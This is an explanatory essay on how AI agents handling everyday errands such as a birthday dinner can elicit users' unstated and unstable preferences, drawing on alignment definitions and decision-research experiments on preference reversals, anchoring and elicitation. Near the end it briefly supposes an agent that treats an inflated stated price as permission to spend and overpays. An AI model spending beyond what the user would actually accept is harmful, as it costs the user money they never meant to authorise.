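# How AI agents should elicit and honor people's unstated and unstable preferences in everyday errands

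## Why an everyday errand is a test of alignment

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for a person (the user) as well as giving advice. It searches, books, pays and writes messages. People now hand agents errands, which are everyday tasks with a loose goal and many acceptable outcomes, such as planning a party or a family trip. Users almost never spell out everything they care about, so the agent has to find out the rest or guess it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, or would endorse. Researchers mostly discuss it with far larger stakes in mind, but even a restaurant booking involves part of the problem, because nobody has told the agent exactly what a good outcome is, and the user may not fully know either.

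Suppose a user writes, "Plan my sister's fortieth birthday dinner, twelve people, a Saturday in June, about $900." A competent friend could start with that, since $75 a head narrows the choice of restaurants and June has only four or five Saturdays. But the user has not said whether the dinner is a surprise, what the guests can eat, how much noise they can stand, or who should sit with whom. It is also unclear whether $900 is a ceiling or a rough idea, and whether it has to cover the wine and the tip.

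### Three kinds of gap

People have good reason to leave things out of a request. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares a fully specified request to a map as large as the country it depicts, which is accurate but useless. A good request gives the essentials and leaves the rest implicit. This causes problems when an unstated detail matters, which depends on the purpose of the request. In the paper's example, the wood of the table hardly matters in a picture of a family at breakfast, unless the picture is meant for a furniture catalog. Similarly, a flight of stairs at the restaurant door is a minor detail unless the sister's grandmother is coming in a wheelchair.

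An unstated wish is a goal or limit that matters to the user but is missing from the request. The gaps in the dinner request fall roughly into the following groups.

| Kind of gap | In the birthday dinner | What could bring it to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsaid facts, which the user knows but did not mention | It is a surprise; one guest has a nut allergy | A plain question |
| Recognizable wishes, which the user would spot on seeing them but would not list | A room quiet enough for conversation; one long table, not three small ones | Real options, or a checklist |
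| Unformed wishes, on which the user has no settled view | Whether to have speeches; whether a private room is worth another $150 | Examples and explanation, which may also shape the answer |

Seating shows how rough the sorting is. The user knows that two cousins are not on speaking terms but hasn't said so. They might not realize that the sister would hate sitting at the head of the table until they see a seating plan, and perhaps nobody has thought about whether the evening is mainly for family or for old friends. Likewise, a user may already know that the $900 is a hard limit without having said so, or may find out how firm it is only when they see what $1,000 would buy.

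There is decent evidence that people commonly have wishes they don't think to state but recognize when shown. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list what would matter in choosing a business school, then tick everything relevant on a master list of 28 items. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 items on average but had listed only 6.0 of those themselves, even though they had all recently chosen a business school. Some of the extra items may be closer to unformed wishes than to forgotten ones, because a list can suggest ideas as well as remind people of them.

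Asking people what they want often doesn't help when they haven't formed a preference yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a standardized test for agents that shop and book travel, includes preferences that arise only when the agent mentions something relevant. In one example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fiber plates in shoes, and so couldn't have asked for them beforehand, sees a pair that has them and wants them. The test also includes wishes that no available option can satisfy, where the agent has to tell the user so and work out a fallback with them. The birthday dinner would be such a case if every quiet restaurant in town cost more than $900.

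Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tried to observe such differences directly. They borrow a distinction from the economics of consumer information between features on which people can state a preference when asked, features they can judge only after seeing examples, and features they need explained. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and go through ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer a question outright, request examples or request an explanation. Every participant requested help at least once, and 44 percent used all three options. People stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. The features people needed help with varied from person to person, so an agent cannot work from a fixed table like the one above.

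The success rates deserve some caution. Saracay and colleagues counted any non-empty written answer as a preference. Everyone who requested help also received it, so the study cannot separate the effect of the help from the effect of hearing the question twice. The finding that people could not answer everything immediately is more reliable.

### Preferences, objectives and trade-offs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a person prefers X to Y. An objective is one thing the user wants from a decision. In Bond and colleagues' example of a summer vacation, the objectives might be to see a new part of the country, be active outdoors and keep costs under control.

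Utility is a number that scores how good an outcome is for someone. In the simplest version, the numbers only rank outcomes, so A gets a higher number than B exactly when the person prefers A to B. This works only if the person's preferences are complete, meaning the person can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Saying *how much* better A is requires further measurement and assumptions.

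Errands strain the completeness condition most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incomplete preferences: those that reflection can complete in exactly one way, those it could complete in several ways, and those it cannot complete because the person has no common basis for comparing the options. A recognizable wish is like the first kind, because the answer already exists and any fair method should reach it. With an unformed wish, two equally fair methods might reach different answers. The result is then a constructed preference, which the user forms at least partly while responding to a question or choice, and which therefore depends on how that question or choice is presented. Laboratory experiments have tested how often this happens. In practice, an agent will find it hard to tell a recognizable wish from an unformed one, because in both cases the user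 looks at a photograph of a private room and says, "Yes, that one."

Then there are trade-offs. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for getting less of another. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, by Keeney and Howard Raiffa, poses it as a question to the decision maker: how much of this would you give up for a fixed improvement in that? One common way to put the answers together is a weighted sum,

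U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each v scores an outcome on one objective and each w is a trade-off weight, a number saying how much a given change on that objective counts against a change on another.

Suppose a loud restaurant would cost $840 and a quiet one $980. If the user would pay up to $200 more for quiet, the quiet restaurant is the better choice, since it costs only $140 more. If quiet is worth $100 to the user, the loud one is better. If $900 is a firm limit, the quiet restaurant is ruled out however much the user values quiet. An agent that books either restaurant has in effect made an assumption about these preferences, even if no one discussed them. The comparison also assumes that the user's objectives don't interact, but here they probably do, since quiet matters more if there will be speeches.

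An agent can learn a user's preferences through elicitation, which means asking questions or showing options, or through inference, which means estimating them from past behavior, stored memory or context without asking. The agent checks back when it pauses to ask the user before an action or choice that the request did not clearly settle.

### In what sense a bad dinner is misalignment

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is *trying* to do what the operator wants, even if it fails. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano adds that an aligned AI would also try to do what the operator wants when deciding whether to ask about apples or oranges.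 It would consider how important it thinks the decision is to the operator, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying it expects the question to be.

That is a fair description of the birthday planner's job. The agent should ask whether the dinner is a surprise before writing to any guest, because the answer matters a great deal, the request gives little clue, and the question takes one line. The color of the napkins matters too little to ask about. Decision theory turns these considerations into a calculation, but even weighing them informally rules out both the agent that never asks and the one that asks about everything. Christiano accepts that an aligned assistant may also misjudge when it is all right to interrupt.

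A bad dinner is therefore not, by itself, evidence of misalignment in Christiano's sense. An agent might book a loud restaurant after a sensible guess, or because it took the first place with a free table. The outcome is the same in both cases, so how the agent handled the missing information is more informative. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines how AI research agents respond to vague queries and sorts the responses into three groups: those that ask a clarifying question, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign that the agent noticed anything missing. Stating an assumption ("I've taken $900 as a firm limit including tip") is underrated, because it takes almost no effort from the user and lets them correct it. A silent guess may be just as accurate, but the user doesn't learn about it until they are at the restaurant.

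*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the best argument for calling this alignment and not just ordinary competence. It treats the matter as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for what goes wrong when one party acts for another. Normally the problem arises because the agent has interests of its own. Ellis and Huang argue that with AI it can arise merely because people cannot fully articulate what they want. For example, a traveler asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

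One experiment tested this with 267 people, who chose between pairs of lotteries and also wrote instructions for an AI. The model correctly predicted 74 percent of a person's new choices when given 13 of their earlier ones, and 71 percent when given their written instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote in the same setting did about as well as the earlier choices, so it was possible to write informative instructions, but people had trouble doing so. The gap is only three percentage points, and choosing lotteries is very different from making a seating plan, but the experiment does show that some information about people's preferences is lost when they write instructions for an AI.

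*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) calls this narrower problem "task alignment", which it defines as establishing a shared understanding between user and agent about the intended task. It separates this from the ability to carry the task out. (A POMDP is a standard model of step-by-step decisions when part of the situation is hidden.)

Current models can understand a preference once someone has expressed it, and can fill in what nearly everybody wants. Nobody has to tell them that the restaurant should be open on the night, or that a birthday usually involves a cake. Some people therefore think this part of alignment is largely done. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that conveying to a computer both what our words mean and what we actually prefer was impossible ten years ago and is possible now. Much of this is right, but knowing what most people want isn't enough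 to know how this particular sister feels about speeches. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan describes how researchers moved from writing objectives down and hoping they were right to learning them from people under uncertainty, but does not think this solved the problem.

Unformed wishes are a problem for the definition itself. Christiano concedes that "what H wants" (H being the operator) is even more problematic than "trying", and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that most alignment methods assume a fixed objective with some information missing, while people often approach an AI before they have worked out their goals. A polished early answer can then cut their thinking short and anchor them to it. This is a position paper with examples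 from writing, education and personal advice, but a finished dinner plan thirty seconds after the request could plausibly have the same effect.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes that preferences adequately represent human values. The broader definition of alignment includes the words "or would endorse" to allow for these cases. But it does not specify who decides what the user would endorse, and that remains a difficulty.

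### What errands can and cannot test

Errands are a good place to study alignment partly because the stakes are low. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, so people can correct a system's errors before they add up. Birthday dinners fit that description across thousands of users. They fit it less well for an individual user, whose sister turns forty only once. Some steps in planning a dinner also can't be undone, such as paying a nonrefundable deposit or sending an invitation that gives away the surprise.

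Errands are also frequent, and their results come within days, so it is possible to learn both whether the plan looked good and how the evening went. The two can differ. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues had 126 people use AI-written plans to answer multi-step questions, and found that the plans people preferred were not reliably the ones that helped them. Those questions had correct answers, whereas dozens of different dinners might have pleased the sister. The lack of a single right answer makes errands harder to score, but more like the decisions people want help with. Feedback after the event is also limited, because guests are polite and the user can't compare the dinner with the alternatives.

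An everyday errand is a seriously limited test of alignment because it involves no adversary trying to turn the agent against its user, no large irreversible harm, and usually no occasion for deliberate deception by the AI. An agent could plan excellent parties and still behave badly in situations that involve these things. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still maintains that the problem is hard and unsolved. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the mundane misalignment of current models could become catastrophic if nobody fixes it. Performance on errands cannot settle whether he is right.

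Five kinds of evidence bear on how an agent should handle the dinner. Experiments on people can show that changing a question changes the answer, though the choices are usually much simpler than a party for twelve. Researchers can use formal theory to work out when asking is worth the trouble, but only under assumptions about the user that may be false. In tests with simulated users, a language model plays the user, usually with hidden preferences that someone wrote in advance. Researchers can then compare many agents on identical errands and count what each one missed, but they learn little about preferences that a user has yet to form. Studies of real planners involve real wishes, but most have small samples. Reports from ordinary use can establish that a particular mishap happens, but seldom how often.

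## Laboratory experiments on whether preferences exist before the question

To find out how much a private room matters for the birthday dinner, an agent could ask the user the most they would pay for one, have them choose between a restaurant with a private room and a cheaper one without, or ask for a score out of ten. If the user already has a preference, all three methods should favor the same restaurant, apart from occasional mistakes. Decision theorists use the term "procedure invariance" for the assumption that a person's preferences do not depend on how they are measured.

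For prices, the assumption has an exact form. Let C(B) be the cash equivalent of an option B, meaning the sum at which the person would be equally happy with B or with the money. Then, for any amount X,

B is better than X exactly when C(B) > X
B and X are equally good exactly when C(B) = X

A user who values the private room at $150 should therefore take the room over $140, and take $160 over the room.

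This assumption fails often enough that many psychologists have given up the view of preferences behind it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to explain the alternatives. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, people might read their own values with some error, as they would a body temperature. They might know them outright, like the multiplication table, or they might form them when someone asks. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly favors the view that people form their values when asked.

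### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that people choose between gambles mostly by the chances of winning, but price them mostly by the amounts of money. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they built on this finding by designing pairs in which they expected people to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

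Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, the price was the lowest amount for which they would sell a ticket to play the bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The table shows the share of all pairs on which people contradicted themselves in each direction.

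| Participants | Stakes | Type of price | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 173 | Imaginary | Selling | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 | Imaginary | Buying | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 | Real money | Selling | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is the important part. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what careless answers alone would produce, and the results were far too lopsided to fit. (Utility theory can excuse some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes what you can gain from it. It has no such excuse for selling prices.)

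Their explanation is that someone pricing a bet starts from the prize and adjusts downward, usually not far enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' expected value. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said the long shot had seemed worth a different amount on its own because "it wasn't being compared with something."

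In the real-money experiment, the researchers also confronted 11 of the 14 participants with their contradictions. If persuasion didn't work, they described a "money pump", in which the experimenter sells you the long shot at your own price, swaps it for the safe bet you say you prefer, and buys the safe bet back at your lower price. You end up with neither bet and less money than you started with. Six people changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing about the money pump, and two kept their original answers. So most of these people did not feel strongly committed to both answers, although it's hard to know how much of the change came from reflection and how much from giving in to an insistent experimenter.

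In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with gamblers instead of students, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. Of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in a typical pair, 87 percent put a higher selling price on the long shot.

Economists were skeptical. David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own experiments, which they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) addressed thirteen objections, including weak incentives, the order of the tasks, bargaining habits, and the suspicion that participants behave oddly around psychologists. By Slovic's account, the reversals persisted, to the economists' surprise. They also persisted with larger payoffs and with the money on the desk in front of the participant.

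A market with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency finally made preference reversals much less common. Slovic credits two teams with eradicating reversals this way, including Grether and Cox (1996) in *The preference reversal phenomenon*. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that the study reduced the frequency of reversals. Either way, the conditions are very different from those of an errand such as planning a sister's fortieth birthday, which a person does once and without losing money for each inconsistent answer.

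Reversals could also occur because people's preferences run in a circle, which would violate transitivity rather than procedure invariance. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations by adding a sum of money that lay between a person's prices for the two bets. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but takes $5 in cash over the long shot. They have priced the long shot too high compared with their own choices. Only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90 percent violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot was by far the largest source.

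The same study found reversals without gambling. Participants considered two payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time, but put a higher price on the later one 75 percent of the time.

### Choosing against matching

The effect does not depend on money either. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing value to make two options equally good. One problem concerned two road-safety programs, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose directly, 67 percent took the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing. If someone thought the program that saved more lives would have to cost less than its actual $55 million to be as good as the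 other, the researchers inferred that this person would reject it at $55 million. Only 4 percent of the inferred choices favored the program that saved more lives.

The researchers' explanation is that people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. They can defend a choice to themselves and others with a simple argument, such as "lives matter most", but to match options they have to work out how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of another. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that judgments of how strongly people preferred an option resembled choices, cash values resembled matching, and rating scales fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) traces the difference to the aim of the task, because people give the main attribute more weight when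 they try to tell options apart than when they try to make them equal.

In the dinner example, the trade-off weights in the previous section's formula may therefore depend on how the agent asks about them. If the agent asks the user to choose, the user may pick the restaurant the sister would like best, since the evening is for her. If the agent asks how much cheaper the other restaurant would have to be to make up the difference, the same user might name a figure that implies the opposite choice. The agent can't resolve this conflict by treating one answer as the true preference and the other as a mistake. Slovic makes this point about gambles. Calling the long shot "overpriced" only compares its price with a choice, and the choice may be distorted too.

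### Seeing options alone or side by side

The experiments described so far varied the kind of question people answered. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) kept the question the same and varied only whether people saw one option or both. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary and to state how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the smaller, intact one.

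According to Hsee, anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, so the number has little influence until they can compare it with another. He tested the idea with two imaginary programmers, one with excellent grades but little experience in the relevant computer language, and the other with mediocre grades but much more experience. Students who judged a single candidate said they had a clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the experience meant. As predicted, the candidate with better grades received better evaluations when different students judged each one, but students who compared the two leaned toward the more experienced candidate.

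Some of the individual comparisons were weak. The smaller dictionary's advantage in separate judgments could have been due to chance (p = 0.1), and so could the experienced programmer's advantage in joint judgments. The switch between separate and joint judgments was much clearer in both studies, but it is a difference between groups, because nobody priced the same dictionary first alone and then alongside the other one.

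In a more striking version, Hsee (1998) found that people judging sets of dinnerware separately valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set containing those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. This can't reflect a considered preference, since the owner of the larger set could throw the broken pieces away. When people saw both sets together, they valued the larger one more. A review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein applies the same explanation to many other studies.

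Most users will find a noise level of 72 decibels, a room of 400 square feet, or a four-hour minimum booking hard to judge without a comparison, just as they would the number of entries in a dictionary. Restaurant descriptions are full of such attributes. If an agent presents only one plan, the user will therefore give extra weight to whatever is easy to judge, such as the photographs. Showing two or three options side by side helps, but it can also draw attention to differences that guests may not notice on the night.

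### Arbitrary numbers that become prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, reported six experiments in which irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay. In the best-known design, business students saw products such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment, and said whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. A later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, reports that students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered an average of $8.64 for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while those in the highest fifth offered an average of $27.91.

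Once people had priced one thing, they priced related things sensibly relative to it, paying more for better quality or larger amounts. This coherence is as important as the arbitrariness, because anyone looking only at the prices would see an orderly set of tastes, which Ariely and colleagues call an illusion of order. They also found that experience with a good did not reduce the arbitrariness, and that market forces did not necessarily do so.

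Later attempts to repeat the pricing result have been less successful. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) applied the same manipulation to ordinary consumer goods and found only very weak effects, and with lotteries they found none. The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. Many Labs (2014), a large replication project, found strong anchoring when people estimated facts such as the distance between two cities. But a threefold difference in the price of wine now looks unusually large, and it would be a mistake to assume that any arbitrary number on the screen will triple a user's budget.

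The anchors in an errand are less arbitrary than those in the laboratory, which makes their effect harder to assess. If the first restaurant an agent shows costs $95 a head, the user learns something about local prices and may reasonably revise the budget. They may also revise it too far because that restaurant came first. An agent can't tell from the user's answer alone how much of the change reflects what the user learned about prices.

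### How a question might form the answer

Two accounts try to explain how people construct preferences. Query theory, a memory-based account that Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, holds that people reach a judgment by silently asking themselves a series of questions, one at a time, such as "What's good about this?" and "What's bad about it?" People recall more and richer material for the earlier questions, partly because recalling one set of reasons temporarily makes the competing reasons harder to recall. The order of the questions therefore affects the judgment, and the task usually suggests an order.

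Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* gives the example of a house sale. The owner thinks first of what is good about the house and the buyer thinks first of its faults, so they arrive at different prices even if they know the same facts. Likewise, people think first of good points when choosing one of three CDs, and of bad points when deciding which one to reject.

Researchers test this by having people list their thoughts in order while they decide. A simple score summarizes the order:

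score = 2(M₋ − M₊) / n

Here n is the number of thoughts, M₊ is the median position of those in favor, and M₋ is the median position of those against. Suppose a user thinks of a private room as quiet, good for speeches, expensive and a little stiff, in that order. The thoughts in favor have a median position of 1.5 and those against 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The opposite order would give −1. In experiments on buying and selling, sellers scored higher than buyers. When the researchers told people to consider the reasons in the opposite of the usual order, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the difference in scores, since people who already value something might simply mention its merits first.

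Weber and Johnson add evidence that small cues can bring particular attributes to mind. In one study, shoppers who had seen a website background of blue sky and clouds were more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. The clouds had made them think of comfort. Weber and Johnson also cite a famous experiment in which words about old age made people walk more slowly, but later researchers failed to reproduce it. The effects of question order don't depend on that result, but the failed replication is a reason to be careful with claims about very subtle cues.

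The other account is that preferences change while people are deciding. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had students rate job features, such as the commute and the kind of office, before seeing any offers. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs, each with two good and two bad features, and rated the features again. Their ratings had shifted to support their choice. Students who took the job with the cubicle now minded cubicles less and cared more about that job's higher salary. The researchers call these changes coherence shifts. Earlier studies had found that they occur mostly before people commit to a choice, so they are not just justifications after the fact.

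The shifts were temporary. For one choice in the second experiment, which had 82 participants, the average rating in favor of the chosen job rose from 0.84 to 1.56 on a scale from −5 to +5. About ten minutes later it had fallen to 1.01, not reliably different from the starting rating. One of the four groups in that experiment took longer to return to its starting ratings, but in the first experiment, the ratings of people who had made the same choice as that group were back to normal after a week. People's choices generally matched their initial leanings, which the shifts strengthened for long enough to let them decide, but did not reverse.

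Simon and colleagues suggest that this helps people make difficult choices without binding them in later ones, but that it might also explain purchases people soon regret. A user's enthusiasm is probably least representative when they say "Yes, book it!" If the deposit is nonrefundable and the restaurant will hold the table overnight, the user loses very little by waiting until morning. Similarly, an agent that stores "doesn't mind a long drive" in memory after a conversation in which the user was talking themselves into a remote cottage could be recording a wish that lasted a quarter of an hour. The jobs in the study were imaginary, however, and Simon and colleagues warn that the results may differ for decisions people keep coming back to.

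### Dinners, outings and vacations

In one of a few experiments that concern leisure directly, the gambles offered prizes like a week's pass to every movie theater in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. According to Slovic's review, preference reversals fell from 41 percent with money prizes to 24 percent with these. This fits the idea that people give dollar prizes too much weight when they price a gamble in dollars. It is also mildly reassuring, because most of what people want from a dinner isn't money. Still, nearly a quarter is a high rate for something as familiar as a meal out.

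George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec studied how people order events in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993). When asked only about a fancy French dinner, most people who liked the idea wanted it sooner rather than later. When the question also included a dinner at a local Greek restaurant, more than half of them put the Greek meal first. In another question, people had to schedule a visit to friends and a visit to a disagreeable aunt. If the visits fell on consecutive weekends, nearly everyone wanted to see the aunt first and end with the pleasant visit. When the visits were half a year apart, that preference largely disappeared, apparently because people no longer saw them as parts of one sequence.

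These outings were also imagined, but the lesson for trip planning seems sound. An agent that just adds up the user's scores for each activity will miss what the user wants from the trip as a whole, such as a strong last day or a rest after the long hike. The agent can also create a wish for a good ending just by presenting the days in sequence.

The agent also has to decide which kind of enjoyment to predict. Derrick Wirtz and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, asked students how much they expected to enjoy their vacation, collected reports during it, and asked again afterward. Students both predicted and remembered stronger positive and negative feelings than they reported during the vacation. Their wish to take a similar trip again was directly related to what they remembered, and not to what they had predicted or reported at the time.

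An agent that asks how last summer's trip went thus collects the kind of evidence that best predicts what the user will choose next, though it is a less accurate record of how the days felt. The study followed students on one kind of vacation and did not manipulate anyone's memories, so it can't establish that memory *causes* the wish to go back. But it does mean that "what the user enjoys" can refer to at least two things, how the user feels at the time and how they remember it later, and a plan could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a user might be miserable during a three-hour wait for a famous view but enjoy telling the story by September.

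### Constructed, discovered or inherent

These experiments don't show that people have no preferences until someone asks. A defender of stable preferences can argue that pricing and choosing measure the same preference with different errors, just as two bathroom scales can give different readings for the same person. Reversals would then be evidence about the methods of measurement. This argument is less convincing because nobody has an independent way to check which method is right.

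Baruch Fischhoff, who helped start this line of research, proposed a range of positions in *Value Elicitation* (1991). At one end, people have articulated values for nearly any question, and the researcher only has to avoid distorting them. At the other end, people have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. In between, they have stable views on some aspects of an issue but not on others. Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values on matters that are familiar, whose consequences they have experienced, and that don't set their roles against each other. These conditions are useful for thinking about errands. For example, the user is paying for the dinner, hosting it and attending as a brother or sister, and these roles may call for different restaurants.

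Plott failed to eliminate preference reversals, but he still argued that people already have consistent preferences. Under his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), they need practice, feedback and a reason to pay attention before their behavior reflects those preferences. He proposed that their first attempts are impulsive and full of mistakes, and that later ones get closer to what they want. The market experiments in which reversals faded support his hypothesis.

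Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that newcomers construct their preferences while experienced people have mostly settled ones. A first-time parent, for example, can't decide whether a heavy stroller is stable or just cumbersome, but a parent on the second child knows to buy a light one. To test how preferences settle, the experiment used something nobody has prior tastes in, annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the points people earned for listening. At first, some of the 84 students only read descriptions, some also heard the noises, and others chose between pairs. Preferences became stable fastest among students who had faced real trade-offs, such as a worse noise for more points. By analogy, a user who has compared a quiet, expensive restaurant with a loud, cheap one should have a steadier view than one who has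 only read a list of features.

However, steadier answers don't prove that a person has discovered an existing preference. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, people were consistent with their own first answers even when those answers came from an arbitrary number. A person could become perfectly consistent with practice and still have settled on different answers from a different starting point. To tell discovery from consistency, researchers need to start people at different points and see whether their answers converge. Plott and the constructive camp disagree about which of the two occurs, and the experiments described here favor different sides.

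Itamar Simonson raises a different objection in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He argues that researchers have concentrated on what context can change and neglected inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike something that may lie dormant until the person encounters it. The runner in the previous section who wanted carbon-fiber plates on first seeing them could be an example, since the runner probably liked running faster before the shoe shop suggested the plates. Simonson's argument is plausible for anything with a strong sensory side, where experience corrects a mistaken guess. It is harder to test than the other views, because a researcher can always attribute a new liking to an existing disposition.

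Each of these views could be right about different parts of the same party. Unsaid facts, such as a nut allergy or the grandmother's wheelchair, stay the same however the agent asks. Someone who flies every month will know whether they want an aisle seat because they have discovered it through repetition with feedback, as Plott describes. Simonson's account fits tastes that a photograph or a first visit can bring out, such as a dislike of loud rooms or a love of swimming in the sea. The constructive view is most convincing for trade-offs between unlike things the user has rarely compared, such as $150 against a private room, an extra museum against a free afternoon, or speeches against more time to talk. It also fits the overall shape of an event, including its theme and order. An agent should trust a single confident answer about any of these trade-offs, or about the event's shape, less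 than one about an allergy.

### From gambles to a party for twelve

The rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often a user's preferences will reverse during a real errand. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs to produce reversals and worked out which features made a pair most effective. In the most effective pair in their second experiment, 40 of 66 people reversed. Experimenters often use options this close in value because they reveal how people decide. If one restaurant is better for the sister in almost every way, the user will probably prefer it however the agent asks.

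In real errands, the user can also sleep on a decision, call a cousin, or remember last year's party, which the experiments don't allow for. But a dinner has far more than two attributes, many of them unfamiliar, and other people's wishes are mixed in with the user's own. It's hard to say whether preferences in real errands are, on balance, more or less stable than those in the experiments. The gamble studies can't settle that, because hardly anyone in them had a reason to care about the answer a month later.

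They also provide little evidence about how much harm a reversal does. Someone who picks the worse of two bets worth nearly the same loses almost nothing on average, and the same is true of choosing between two equally good restaurants. A wrong price can do more harm. In the first experiment, people chose reasonably between the bets but asked far too much for the long shots. The nearest equivalent in an errand is a user who picks sensibly between two restaurants but, when asked the most they would pay for the private room, names a figure well above what they would accept if they saw the bill. If the agent treats that figure as permission to spend, it can overpay by a lot while following the user's stated wishes exactly.

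## Experiments and professional methods for drawing out what people want

Decision analysts, who advise companies and public agencies on difficult choices, were dealing with unstated wishes long before AI agents ran errands. They have methods for listing what a client cares about and working out how much each item should count. An agent planning a family trip could borrow these methods, but a professional may spend hours on them, and a user who wants a weekend away will probably give the agent a couple of minutes. It therefore helps to know which parts of the methods reveal the most about what a person wants.

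### How much people leave off their own lists

The business-school study described earlier, in which people recognized more objectives than they had listed, was the first of three by Bond and colleagues. The 62 students marked which items on the master list they had already written down, then ranked their top ten. They had thought of most of the objectives near the top unaided, but 71 percent had missed at least one of their top five, and 10 percent had missed their most important one.

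The students with the shortest lists didn't tick the most extra items, which suggests that the omissions weren't just a matter of not bothering to write more. But the students ranked their objectives minutes after seeing which ones they had missed, and that could have influenced the ranking. In a second study, executive MBA students therefore did the ranking a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives were their own. The omissions looked even worse, with 79 percent having missed one of their top five objectives and 35 percent the most important one.

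Both groups were looking back on a choice they had already made. The third study followed 28 MBA students who were still choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder partway through, and were encouraged to consult other people. They still thought of only 6.8 relevant objectives and recognized 7.9 more. On a nine-point importance scale, they rated the objectives they had thought of 7.4 on average and the ones they had missed 6.8.

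Keeney found something similar at Seagate, the disk-drive maker, when he helped its new software company settle on its aims in the 1990s. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and other groups, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. On average, each executive had mentioned 14 of these, or 36 percent, and only one had mentioned more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because it is easy to agree to a list in a group. For example, only one executive had mentioned "be a good corporate citizen", but few would object to it.

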